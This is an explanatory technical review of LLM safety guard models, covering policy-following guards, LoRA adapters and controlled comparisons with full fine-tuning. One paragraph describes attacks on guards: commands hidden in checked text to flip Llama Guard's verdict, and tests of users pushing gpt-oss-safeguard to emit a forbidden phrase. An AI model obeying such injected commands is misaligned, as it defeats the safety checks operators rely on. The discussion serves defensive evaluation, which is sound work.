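### Can conversations about topics teach a guard to follow new rules?

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a guard becomes more adaptable if it also learns to enforce rules unrelated to harm. They used a dataset of 1,080 dialogues in which instructions tell a chatbot which task to help with, such as arranging an eye test or closing a bank account. The dialogues include harmless but off-topic questions, such as one about trends in digital payments from a customer closing an account. For each user message, the model has to decide from the instructions whether to engage. The rules change from one dialogue to the next, so the model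 can't memorise them.

The team trained one guard on these dialogues together with Aegis 2.0, then compared it with a guard trained on Aegis 2.0 alone. Both received definitions of four categories that Ghosh and colleagues describe as absent from the training policy. The financial category, for instance, permits general information about investing but forbids personal recommendations and misleading claims. The F1 scores were:

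| New category | Aegis 2.0 alone | With topic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Prompts for sexual or gory images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

All four scores rose, by 0.04 on average. But the three advice categories are not entirely new, because the full Aegis 2.0 list already includes "Unauthorised advice". This may be why the guard trained without the dialogues already did well on legal and medical advice. A language model also wrote the test prompts, and the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between seeds.

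The two guards may also differ in their instructions, not just their training data. Ghosh and colleagues write that instructions with category descriptions are the closest match to the topic dialogues, which suggests that they trained the combined guard with descriptions. They trained the standard guard with a list of category names. If so, part of the gain could come from training on descriptions, since the four new categories also came with descriptions. On the four usual tests, the combined guard averages 0.816, 0.008 above the standard guard but only 0.004 above the guard trained with descriptions and refusals. Training both guards with the same style of instructions would separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the topic dialogues.

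Results on other image prompts were mixed. On an internal set of 1,860 prompts, adding the dialogues lowered F1 for harmful prompts from 0.902 to 0.844. On a public set chosen because the prompts often produce nudity, adding them raised F1 from 0.318 to 0.613. The dialogues probably make the guard more responsive to new rules, but the experiment doesn't show how large or reliable the effect is. Nvidia still included about 8,000 topic-following samples in the training data for the guard it released.

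### Guards that take a written policy

Some guard models let the operator write the whole policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy behind its labels and has to infer the rules from thousands of examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models receive the policy and the text together, write out their reasoning, and then give a verdict. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

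The method comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained a model by giving it policies and texts to label, and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. The model learns to apply the policy it is given, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on labelled conversations mostly teaches it to apply one particular policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the internal test, the model receives several policies at once and has to label the text correctly under all of them. The other two use public datasets and report F1:

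| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safety training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

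A model can score 46.3% and still get most policies right, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, that score would require about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would require about 93%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. The strict scoring also magnifies differences between models. The larger model's lead of 13.8 points over its untrained counterpart would correspond to about six points per policy with five policies, or three with ten, which is closer to its gains of 2.5 and 2.6 points on the public sets.

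None of these tests shows how well the models follow an unfamiliar policy. The internal test used OpenAI's own policies, and the company doesn't say how much they resemble the ones used in training. The public tests also used OpenAI's policies or a short adaptation of them. A better test would have the guard label the same texts under two policies that require opposite verdicts, such as one that bans discussion of cheating in games and one that permits it. A guard that ignored the policy would get exactly half of the verdicts right, however well it detected harmful text.

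gpt-oss-safeguard accepts any policy, but OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and compute-intensive to check everything on a platform. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant messages, then passes only those to Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, safety reasoning still used up to 16% of total computing power. gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning helps developers revise a policy, but OpenAI warns that it may include rules that aren't in the policy.

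Qwen3Guard offers a more limited choice. Zaratiana and colleagues describe its three verdicts as "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", with "controversial" meant for texts on which policies differ. An operator can count "controversial" as safe or unsafe, as with "Needs Caution" in Aegis 2.0, but this changes only how strict the guard is. It doesn't help the gaming forum, which may forbid requests for cheating software that most safety policies wouldn't cover.

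Guards that follow written instructions can also be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text they check. Inan and colleagues warn that a user could insert a command that changes Llama Guard's verdict. OpenAI tested a related weakness in gpt-oss-safeguard by having users try to make the models write a phrase the operator's instructions had forbidden. The larger model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the same models without the safety training. The rates may differ when the models classify text, because these tests used chat, which OpenAI doesn't recommend the models for. An attacker can also try to lower a classification head's score, but a head trained without written instructions hasn't been trained to follow commands.

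## What does LoRA change in a model, and what does it save?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only a small set of added weights, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. This greatly reduces the computing resources needed to train and store a guard model, but not those needed to run it.

### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the model's internal state at each layer. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns an input x into an output Wx. Full fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to this matrix, and training can set each of its d × k numbers separately. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed building the change from two much thinner matrices instead:

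h = Wx + (α/r)BAx.

A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is called the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B determines how each of them changes the output. At rank 1, the update can change the output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input, while at rank 16 it can combine 16 directions. The constant α scales the update.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 values each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.78% as many. In general, for a d × k matrix at rank r, LoRA trains r(d + k) values instead of dk.

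Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. B can start at zero, but A can't as well. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output h, the gradients for the two matrices are

- for B: (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A: (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ.

While B is zero, the gradient for A is zero, so the first step changes only B. After that, both matrices can change. If A also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

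Hu and colleagues expected such a restricted update to be enough because earlier research had found that pretrained models can learn a new task even when training can adjust them in only a few directions. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices with 12,288 rows. Full fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make low-rank changes, however. In a study of Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, cited by Alderete and colleagues, capturing 90% of the variance in the full update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter (the trained A and B matrices). LoRA therefore finds a different solution, and only experiments can show whether it classifies as accurately as full fine-tuning.

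### Which matrices to adapt

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four main matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, and the value and output matrices determine what information it receives.

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, partly for simplicity. Dettmers and colleagues later found that adapting just the query and value matrices of LLaMA 7B fell short of full fine-tuning, while adapting every linear layer matched it. Alderete and colleagues, who cite this work, therefore adapt all the attention and feed-forward matrices in their Ettin models. At rank 16 this adds 8,114,176 weights to a model of 400 million, or about 2%. The share is higher than in the example above because the matrices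 are smaller. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the number of values trained at rank 16 is 3.1% of the number in the matrix. Two guards with the same rank can therefore differ a lot in how much of the model can change during training.

### The scale of the update

The factor α/r affects how fast the model learns. Hu and colleagues note that, with the usual optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, the size of each training step. They set α once and divide by r so that they don't have to retune the other settings for every rank.

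Dividing by r can overcorrect. Call the scale factor s, and suppose training takes one plain gradient step with learning rate η while B is still zero. B becomes −ηs g(Ax)ᵀ, so the output for the same input changes by

−ηs²‖Ax‖² g.

The term ‖Ax‖² is a sum of r squares, so it grows roughly in proportion to r. If s = α/r, the whole change shrinks in proportion to 1/r, so raising the rank from 16 to 64 cuts it to a quarter. If s = α/√r, the change doesn't depend on the rank. Kalajdzievski proposed the second rule, rank-stabilised scaling, in 2023 after finding that higher ranks brought no gain under the original one. The calculation is only a rough guide to real training, because common optimisers also rescale each weight's step.

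Alderete and colleagues use the rank-stabilised rule with r = 16 and α = 64, so they multiply BA by 16, whereas the original rule would give 4. Many other researchers use the original rule and set α to twice the rank, which gives a factor of 2. A learning rate that works well with one of these factors may be far too high or too low with another, so a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning can depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the learning rate for each.

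### Memory and storage

During full fine-tuning, the computer stores a gradient for each weight as well as the weight itself. The widely used Adam optimiser also keeps running averages of that gradient and of its square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that LoRA needs these three extra numbers only for the adapter's weights.

Ghosh and colleagues trained the Aegis 2.0 guard as an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights. If each number takes two bytes, full fine-tuning of that model needs about 64 GB for the weights, gradients and averages. A rank-16 adapter on every linear layer would have about 42 million weights. Training it would take 16 GB for the model's fixed weights and about 0.3 GB for the adapter's own weights, gradients and averages. Both methods also need memory for the intermediate results of each training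 text.

On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the fixed model. Each graphics processor handled 43.1 tokens per second instead of 32.5. This cut training time by only about 25%, because the computer still has to run each text through the whole model and carry the gradient back through the fixed layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones.

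LoRA's largest saving is in storage. With rank 4 on the query and value matrices only, an adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for a full copy of the model. A hundred adapters plus the base model would take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A provider of guard models could therefore keep a separate adapter for each customer's policy, or a permissive and a defensive adapter for the same base model.

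Once the optimiser's share is gone, the fixed weights take up most of the remaining memory. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses them to four bits each and trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on top. Four bits allow only 16 values, which the method spaces to suit the typical distribution of a model's weights. The compression introduces some rounding error, but eight billion weights need about 4 GB instead of 16 GB.

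This makes it possible to train an eight-billion-weight guard on much smaller machines. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) used QLoRA to further train three existing guards of that size, including Llama Guard 3 and a guard from Nvidia. The training used rank 16, α = 32, a learning rate of 0.0002 and three passes through 779 conversations.

### The cost of each message

After training, a developer can add (α/r)BA to W and store the result. The merged guard has as many weights as the original model and runs at the same speed. Earlier adapter methods inserted extra layers, which the computer has to process one after another. Hu and colleagues timed two of these methods on GPT-2 and found that they added 21% and 30% to the running time for a single text of 128 tokens, but only 2% to 3% for 32 longer texts processed at once. A guard often has to check one short message while a user waits, so its delay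 with these methods would have been closer to the 21% to 30% range.

Merging makes it hard for a provider with many customers to process messages together when they need different adapters. The provider can instead keep the adapters separate and choose one for each message, but this adds some computation.

A guard trained with LoRA still runs its whole base model on every message. If the base model has eight billion weights, the guard needs all of them in memory, alongside the assistant's weights, even if LoRA trained only 0.5% as many.

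The amount of computation also depends on the length of the text. Kim tried to reduce it by giving the guard a list of the user's messages without the assistant's replies, which shortened test conversations from over 3,000 tokens to between 173 and 288. The effect on recall varied with the model and the list format. On a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8% with one format but fell to about 34% and 31% with two others. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 75.1% to 24.5% even with the best format. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so even the 93.8% doesn't show that a guard can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones using the shortened text.

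### LoRA-Guard: one model for chat and safety

A phone may have enough memory for a chat model but not for a separate guard model of similar size as well. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the chat model's own weights for both chatting and guarding. The chat model already has to represent the meaning of a conversation in order to reply, and a guard needs much of the same information.

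The system never merges its adapter into the chat model's weights, so it can switch the adapter on and off. To answer the user, it runs the chat model with the adapter off and uses the normal text output. To check a text, it turns the adapter on and sends the final internal state to a classification head, which gives a safe/unsafe score and a score for each harm category. The chat model's answers stay exactly the same because its own weights never change. Training a chat model to review its own answers, by contrast, could make it worse at chatting.

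Elesedy and colleagues built guards on three of Meta's Llama chat models, with one, three and eight billion weights. They adapted the query and key matrices at rank 32 with α = 64, and trained on about 25,000 question–answer pairs from the smaller release of BeaverTails. Half of the loss came from the safe/unsafe score, and the 14 harm categories shared the other half equally. These are the results on 3,021 test pairs from the same dataset, with the median of three seeds for the guards that the team trained:

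| Guard | Weights added to the chat system | Average precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, 1B chat model | 3 million | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| LoRA-Guard, 3B chat model | 9 million | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| LoRA-Guard, 8B chat model | 10 million | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Head only, 8B chat model | 57,400 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
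| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

LoRA-Guard needs far less memory than a separate guard model. At two bytes per weight, it adds 20 to 30 MB to the largest chat model, while Llama Guard 3 8B adds 16 GB.

The paper's claim that LoRA-Guard outperforms existing guards is weaker. LoRA-Guard has higher average precision and finds far more harmful pairs, but it flags 11% to 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 3% for Llama Guard 3. It also had the advantage of training on BeaverTails, whose broad categories include controversial politics and dishonesty. Llama Guard 3 was following a different policy, so some of its misses are probably texts that its own policy permits.

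The order reverses on OpenAI's moderation set, which neither guard was built for. Average precision is 0.85 to 0.86 for the LoRA-Guard models, 0.88 for the smaller Llama Guard 3 and 0.94 for the larger one. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of about 50% for LoRA-Guard on this set, but that figure is doubtful. The share of harmful texts in a test set can be calculated from a guard's precision, recall and false-positive rate. That share should be the same for every guard if they all classified the same texts, but the published figures imply about 81% for the LoRA-Guard rows and 61% for the Llama Guard rows.

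The "head only" row shows how much the unchanged chat model already represents. A head with 57,400 weights and no adapter reaches an average precision of 0.93. Adding the adapter raises this to 0.95 and halves the false-positive rate, but slightly lowers recall. Asking the chat model directly whether a conversation describes harmful behaviour worked much worse. The three-billion-weight model flagged 99% of the harmful pairs and 99% of the harmless ones.

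Sharing weights between the chat model and the guard saves memory but not computation. The adapter changes the internal state from the first layer on, so the guard can't reuse what the chat model computed while processing the prompt, and the system has to run the text through the whole model a second time. A head without an adapter could in principle avoid the second pass, because it uses the same internal state that the chat model uses to generate its answer.

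A small separate guard may be faster than LoRA-Guard if the chat model is large. Checking a message with LoRA-Guard on the eight-billion-weight model takes roughly eight times as much computation as checking it with Llama Guard 3 1B, but the separate guard needs an extra 2 GB of memory. LoRA-Guard makes most sense when the device doesn't have that much memory to spare or the chat model is small.

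The method also ties the guard to one chat model. A developer needs that model's weights, so the method doesn't work for an assistant available only through a company's online service. A new version of the chat model will usually need a new adapter. The harm categories are fixed in the head. Elesedy and colleagues suggest that this type of guard could learn to follow a written list of categories, as Llama Guard does, but they didn't test this.

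## Does LoRA match full fine-tuning for guard models?

The best controlled evidence comes from a small encoder that classifies prompts, where LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the learning rate is set correctly. The evidence is much weaker for guard models with around eight billion parameters, where LoRA saves the most memory.

### The comparison in Aegis 2.0

Ghosh and colleagues write that guards trained on Aegis 2.0 with parameter-efficient methods compete with leading guards whose developers fully fine-tuned them on much larger datasets. They support this with F1 scores on four tests:

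| Guard | OpenAI set, prompts | WildGuard test, prompts | WildGuard test, responses | XSTest, responses | Published average | Mean of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.374 | 0.472 | 0.261 | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.338 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.789 | 0.121 | 0.214 | 0.558 | 0.385 | 0.421 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.759 | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.908 | 0.723 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untuned | 0.706 | 0.806 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
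| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.764 | 0.790 |
| LoRA guard | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| LoRA guard, with topic dialogues | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 | 0.828 |

The last column gives recalculated averages. For the OpenAI service and the three Llama Guards, the published average doesn't equal the mean of the published scores, so either the averages or some of the scores must be wrong. The discrepancy matters most for Llama Guard 3 8B, which the LoRA guard leads by 0.044 on the published averages but by only 0.018 on the recalculated ones. The LoRA guard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 8B on the two WildGuard tests and lower on the other two.

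Training with LoRA raised the untuned model's average from 0.738 to 0.808. The table can't show whether full fine-tuning would have raised it more, because the guards differ in too many other ways. WildGuard started from a version of Mistral-7B, not Llama 3.1, and was trained on 86,759 items labelled mostly by GPT-4. Llama Guard 3 8B has the same base model as the LoRA guard, but Meta trained it on unreleased data under its own policy.

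The choice of tests also favours WildGuard. Three of the four scores come from its own test set and XSTest, which are both in domain for it, as Ghosh and colleagues note under their table. On the OpenAI set, the only test that is out of domain for both guards, the LoRA guard scores 0.049 higher than WildGuard.

The team's comparison of label sources suggests that labels explain much of the remaining 0.020 gap between the LoRA guard and WildGuard. With WildGuard's response labels instead of the jury's, the LoRA guard's average rose to 0.824, only 0.004 below WildGuard. With conversation labels, it fell to 0.653. The tuning method was the same, so changing the label source alone moved the average by 0.171, far more than the original gap.

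The missing comparison is with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fully fine-tuned on the same Aegis 2.0 data. The team probably had the hardware for it. Its eight A100 graphics processors have at least 320 GB of memory in total, and full fine-tuning of this model at two bytes per number needs about 64 GB, not counting intermediate results. Elesedy and colleagues' comparison of LoRA-Guard with Llama Guard has the same weakness, because those two guards were also trained on different data.

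### A controlled experiment

Alderete and colleagues designed their study to remove these differences. They trained the matched 400-million-weight Ettin encoder and decoder on the same 29,095 Aegis 2.0 prompts. They trained every model for one pass through the data, in 1,818 steps of 16 prompts, and tested it on the same 1,709 prompts. Full fine-tuning changed all 396 million weights, about fifty times as many as LoRA at rank 16.

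The encoder had a classification head. One version of the decoder also had a head, a second generated only a verdict, and a third generated a verdict followed by a reason. The team trained the encoder and the first two decoder versions 15 times each with LoRA and 15 times each with full fine-tuning, using the same list of seeds for both methods. For each seed, the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs of a given design received the prompts in the same order and started with the same values in any new head.

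Such controls matter because mistakes in setting up LoRA can go unnoticed. A developer lists the matrices to adapt by name, and the software library reports an error only if none of the names match. If half of them match, LoRA adapts only half the intended matrices and the model scores lower. The team's own software stops if any name fails to match, but it missed a different error. In the first runs of the LoRA decoder with a head, most of the new head stayed frozen at its random starting values. The team found this afterwards and repeated all 15 runs. Otherwise, they would have attributed the effect of a configuration mistake to LoRA itself.

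The paper is a preprint, and all six authors work for Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. They fixed their main analysis plans before the runs, which makes it harder to select a convenient result. They promise to release their code and the record of each run, but had not done so publicly when they wrote the paper.

### How do researchers test whether two methods are equivalent?

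Failing to find a significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. Suppose a team trains three models with each method, and the scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then extends about 4.5 points in each direction, so the team would usually find no significant difference even if the true gap were three points.

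An equivalence test starts by assuming that two methods differ by at least a certain margin, then looks for evidence against that assumption. The researchers first choose the margin, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then have to reject both the hypothesis that the first method leads by at least the margin and the hypothesis that the second does. Testing each at the 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. If it does, the methods count as equivalent. If it lies entirely outside, they are not equivalent, and if it crosses the boundary, the test is inconclusive.

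Alderete and colleagues set the margin at two points of balanced accuracy before any run. They chose it because, with 1,709 test prompts, one model's score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the margin is roughly two standard errors. A two-point drop may still matter to an operator, because on this test it means about 34 more wrong verdicts.

### Results at conventional learning rates

The team first used learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. They based the choice on earlier research, described below, in which LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher. These are the mean balanced accuracies at those rates:

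| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | 82.57% | 84.63% | 2.06 points | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.75 points | 1.87 to 3.64 |
| Decoder, generated verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.65 points | 1.59 to 3.70 |

For the encoder, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.99 points across seeds under LoRA and 0.39 under full fine-tuning. The standard error of the difference is therefore

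√[(1.99² + 0.39²)/15] ≈ 0.52 points.

Multiplying this by 1.70, the critical value for a 90% interval with this many runs, gives 0.89 points on either side of 2.06, or an interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The interval excludes zero, so full fine-tuning was better at these rates. It also crosses the two-point boundary, so the test doesn't show whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The team had to choose the margin in advance because the same interval would have made the methods equivalent under a three-point margin and different under a one-point margin.

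A few bad runs don't explain the gap. Ten of the 15 LoRA encoders scored below the worst fully fine-tuned one, and dropping the highest and lowest fifth of the seeds still left at least three quarters of the deficit in each pair. But a study with only one run per method could have found a large gap or none, since LoRA trailed by 7.46 points with seed 43 and the two methods were level with seed 55.

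The gap didn't shrink with more training data either. On the encoder, it was 1.44 points after 4,000 prompts, 2.34 after 12,000 and 2.06 at the end. On the decoder with a head, it grew from 0.72 to 2.75.

Switching from a classification head to a generated verdict changed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning by only 0.10 points, though the 95% interval (−1.74 to 1.54) means a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The researchers had expected a larger gap with a generated verdict. LoRA keeps the decoder's original output layer fixed, so it can change the verdict only by changing the internal state that feeds that layer, whereas a new head trains in full under both methods. The gap disappeared when the decoder also learned to write a reason after its verdict, a result the next section examines.

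### Why did the learning rate matter more for LoRA?

The team then trained the encoder at six learning rates under each method, with five seeds per rate, and scored it on 1,099 validation prompts that they used for nothing else. The table gives each rate as a multiple of the conventional one:

| Learning rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
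| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 (conventional) | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2½ | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both did best at a quarter of their conventional learning rates. The tenfold ratio between the two rates was therefore a good choice, but both rates were too high. Using the conventional rates lowered full fine-tuning's score by 0.2 points and LoRA's by 3.4, so a comparison at those rates mostly measured how sensitive each method was to an excessive learning rate.

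The team needed the separate validation prompts because choosing a rate by its test score overstates how well it performs. In an earlier search on the test set, the three lower rates raised LoRA's score by 1.04 to 1.34 points. But even if five rates were equally good, the best of their noisy averages would appear to gain about 1.03 points by luck.

After choosing the learning rates, Alderete and colleagues repeated the main test with 15 seeds per method. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The 90% interval for LoRA's 0.37-point lead runs from 0.00 to 0.75, well within the two-point margin, so the methods count as equivalent, as they would with a one-point margin. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points, so its earlier unreliability also came largely from the learning rate.

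Part of this change came from full fine-tuning, which scored 0.56 points lower at its selected rate than at the conventional one. The selected rate had scored higher on the validation prompts, but by a margin that could easily be noise. This doesn't affect the conclusion much, because full fine-tuning leads by only 0.18 points if each method keeps its better test result.

The result also helps rule out the explanation that LoRA originally did worse because its adapter was too small to represent a good classifier. The adapter had the same rank and number of weights in both tests, yet lowering the learning rate closed the gap.

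LoRA's scale factor may explain why the conventional learning rate did so poorly. The factor was 16 in these experiments but 2 in the research that suggested the tenfold ratio. The optimiser at first moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the first steps changed the model about eight times as much as they would have at the same rate with a factor of 2. This is an inference from the settings, and testing it would mean repeating the search with the smaller factor. It doesn't explain why full fine-tuning did slightly better at a lower rate.

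The decoder results are harder to interpret because the team didn't run the same search there. They did retrain the LoRA decoder that generates its verdict, using half its conventional learning rate. Its score rose by 1.67 points, which would cut its deficit to full fine-tuning from 2.65 points to about one. But they didn't retrain the fully fine-tuned decoder at other learning rates, and its score might also improve.

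The equivalence applies to prompts written like those in Aegis. At the conventional rates, changing only spaces and quotation marks kept the encoder's gap between 2.03 and 2.21 points. Rewriting the prompts in capitals widened it to 6.25 points and reversed the order on the decoder with a head, where LoRA led by 2.88 points. The team reported no such test for the encoders with tuned rates.

### Why do other studies find a gap?

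Earlier research on ordinary language tasks mostly finds a small advantage for full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues cite two examples. In Ding and colleagues (2023), LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) criticised earlier claims that parameter-efficient tuning equals full fine-tuning. Many of the studies behind those claims chose the best version of a model and reported its score on the same data, without testing whether differences were significant. When the paper used separate data for choosing and scoring models, and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

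The smallest of these gaps, a 0.70-point lead for full fine-tuning, came from large tasks with searched learning rates. Alderete and colleagues describe it as consistent with their own result, which is true in that both differences are small and within their two-point margin. But their interval for the tuned encoder runs from a 0.75-point lead for LoRA to no difference, so it excludes a 0.70-point lead for full fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and tasks, and either could explain the discrepancy.

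The largest gaps come from harder training problems. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched the learning rate for every method. They tested code with 164 Python problems and mathematics with school-level word problems. When they continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, LoRA fell short at every rank:

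| Training | Best LoRA result | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4% of problems solved | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Questions and answers about code | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematical questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The best result in each row used rank 256. Rank mattered a great deal on the code questions, where LoRA solved 35.8% of the problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data. On the mathematics questions, LoRA already solved 62.4% at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics in English is closer to the pretraining data, so the model needs to change less.

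The same reasoning can explain why rank 16 was enough for the guard. Each Aegis prompt has one of two labels, so all 29,095 labels together carry at most 29,095 bits of information, and the adapter has more than eight million weights to store what it learns. The code dataset contains 73 million tokens, and the model has to learn to write whole programs. Biderman and colleagues regard common classification tasks as too easy for modern models to reveal LoRA's limits. Their results are therefore compatible with the guard results, and a small classifier may not need the high ranks that help with code.

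Even on the easy guard task, LoRA lost to full fine-tuning by two to three points when its learning rate was too high. Biderman and colleagues also found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. They recommend choosing the highest rate at which training remains stable. That would have been risky for the Ettin encoder, because training at the conventional rate finished without obvious failure, yet accuracy was more than three points below the best. Scoring several rates on validation data is safer.

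### Does LoRA preserve more of the original model?

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose some of what it learned in pretraining, which researchers call forgetting. Some forgetting is harmless in a separate guard model, because it doesn't need to chat. But it may need its general knowledge of language to handle slang, unfamiliar subjects or new ways of disguising a request. Two fine-tuning methods that score equally on the training dataset could therefore perform differently on other data.

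Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and basic science. After training on code questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests and the LoRA model at rank 64 averaged 50.9%. But after 16 passes of training on mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256. In tests on code, LoRA at rank 256 also forgot less than models trained with weight decay or dropout, two standard methods for restraining training.

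Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, an encoder, on six classification tasks until the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, then compared the weight matrices. Any matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a number that gives its strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing strong directions, while LoRA added new strong ones, called "intruder dimensions", that resembled none of the originals.

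To test whether the intruder dimensions did harm, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. The models recovered much of what they had forgotten and lost very little accuracy on the new task, which is good evidence that these dimensions cause forgetting. Even so, the LoRA models usually forgot less than the fully fine-tuned ones. Depending on the scale factor and learning rate, some forgot more, although their accuracy on the task was nearly identical. The damage also built up when the team trained a LoRA model on one task after another, much as a developer would when updating a guard for each new jailbreak.

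Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, conclude instead that full fine-tuning forgets less than LoRA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates, using the same optimiser for full fine-tuning as for pretraining, and measured learning and forgetting at several points during training. For each LoRA model in the GPT-2 experiments, there was a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The results for Llama-2-7B on mathematics were similar.

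The disagreement comes largely from how the studies chose the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods using the rate at which each learned the new task best. For full fine-tuning, that rate causes a lot of forgetting. Liu and colleagues could reproduce this result with the same choice, but they also considered lower rates, at which full fine-tuning learns slightly less and forgets much less. LoRA will probably preserve more of the original model if a developer tunes only for accuracy on the new task, but full fine-tuning may do better if the developer also considers forgetting when choosing the rate.

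None of these three studies trained a guard model, and Alderete and colleagues didn't measure forgetting directly. At conventional learning rates, their LoRA encoder was less accurate than the fully fine-tuned one on other safety datasets too, so there is no sign in the guard-model results that LoRA improved robustness by changing the model less.

### From 400 million to eight billion weights

The controlled experiment used models so small that LoRA hardly affects the cost of training. At four bytes per number, the weights, gradients and optimiser averages for full fine-tuning of a 400-million-weight model take about 6.3 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Apart from some pilots on a laptop, Alderete and colleagues ran all their experiments on rented cards, for a total of $88.60. A developer of such a small guard can therefore try both methods. An eight-billion-weight guard would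 need about 128 GB at the same precision, which LoRA cuts to about 33 GB. It would be much more useful to know whether LoRA matches the accuracy of full fine-tuning at that size.

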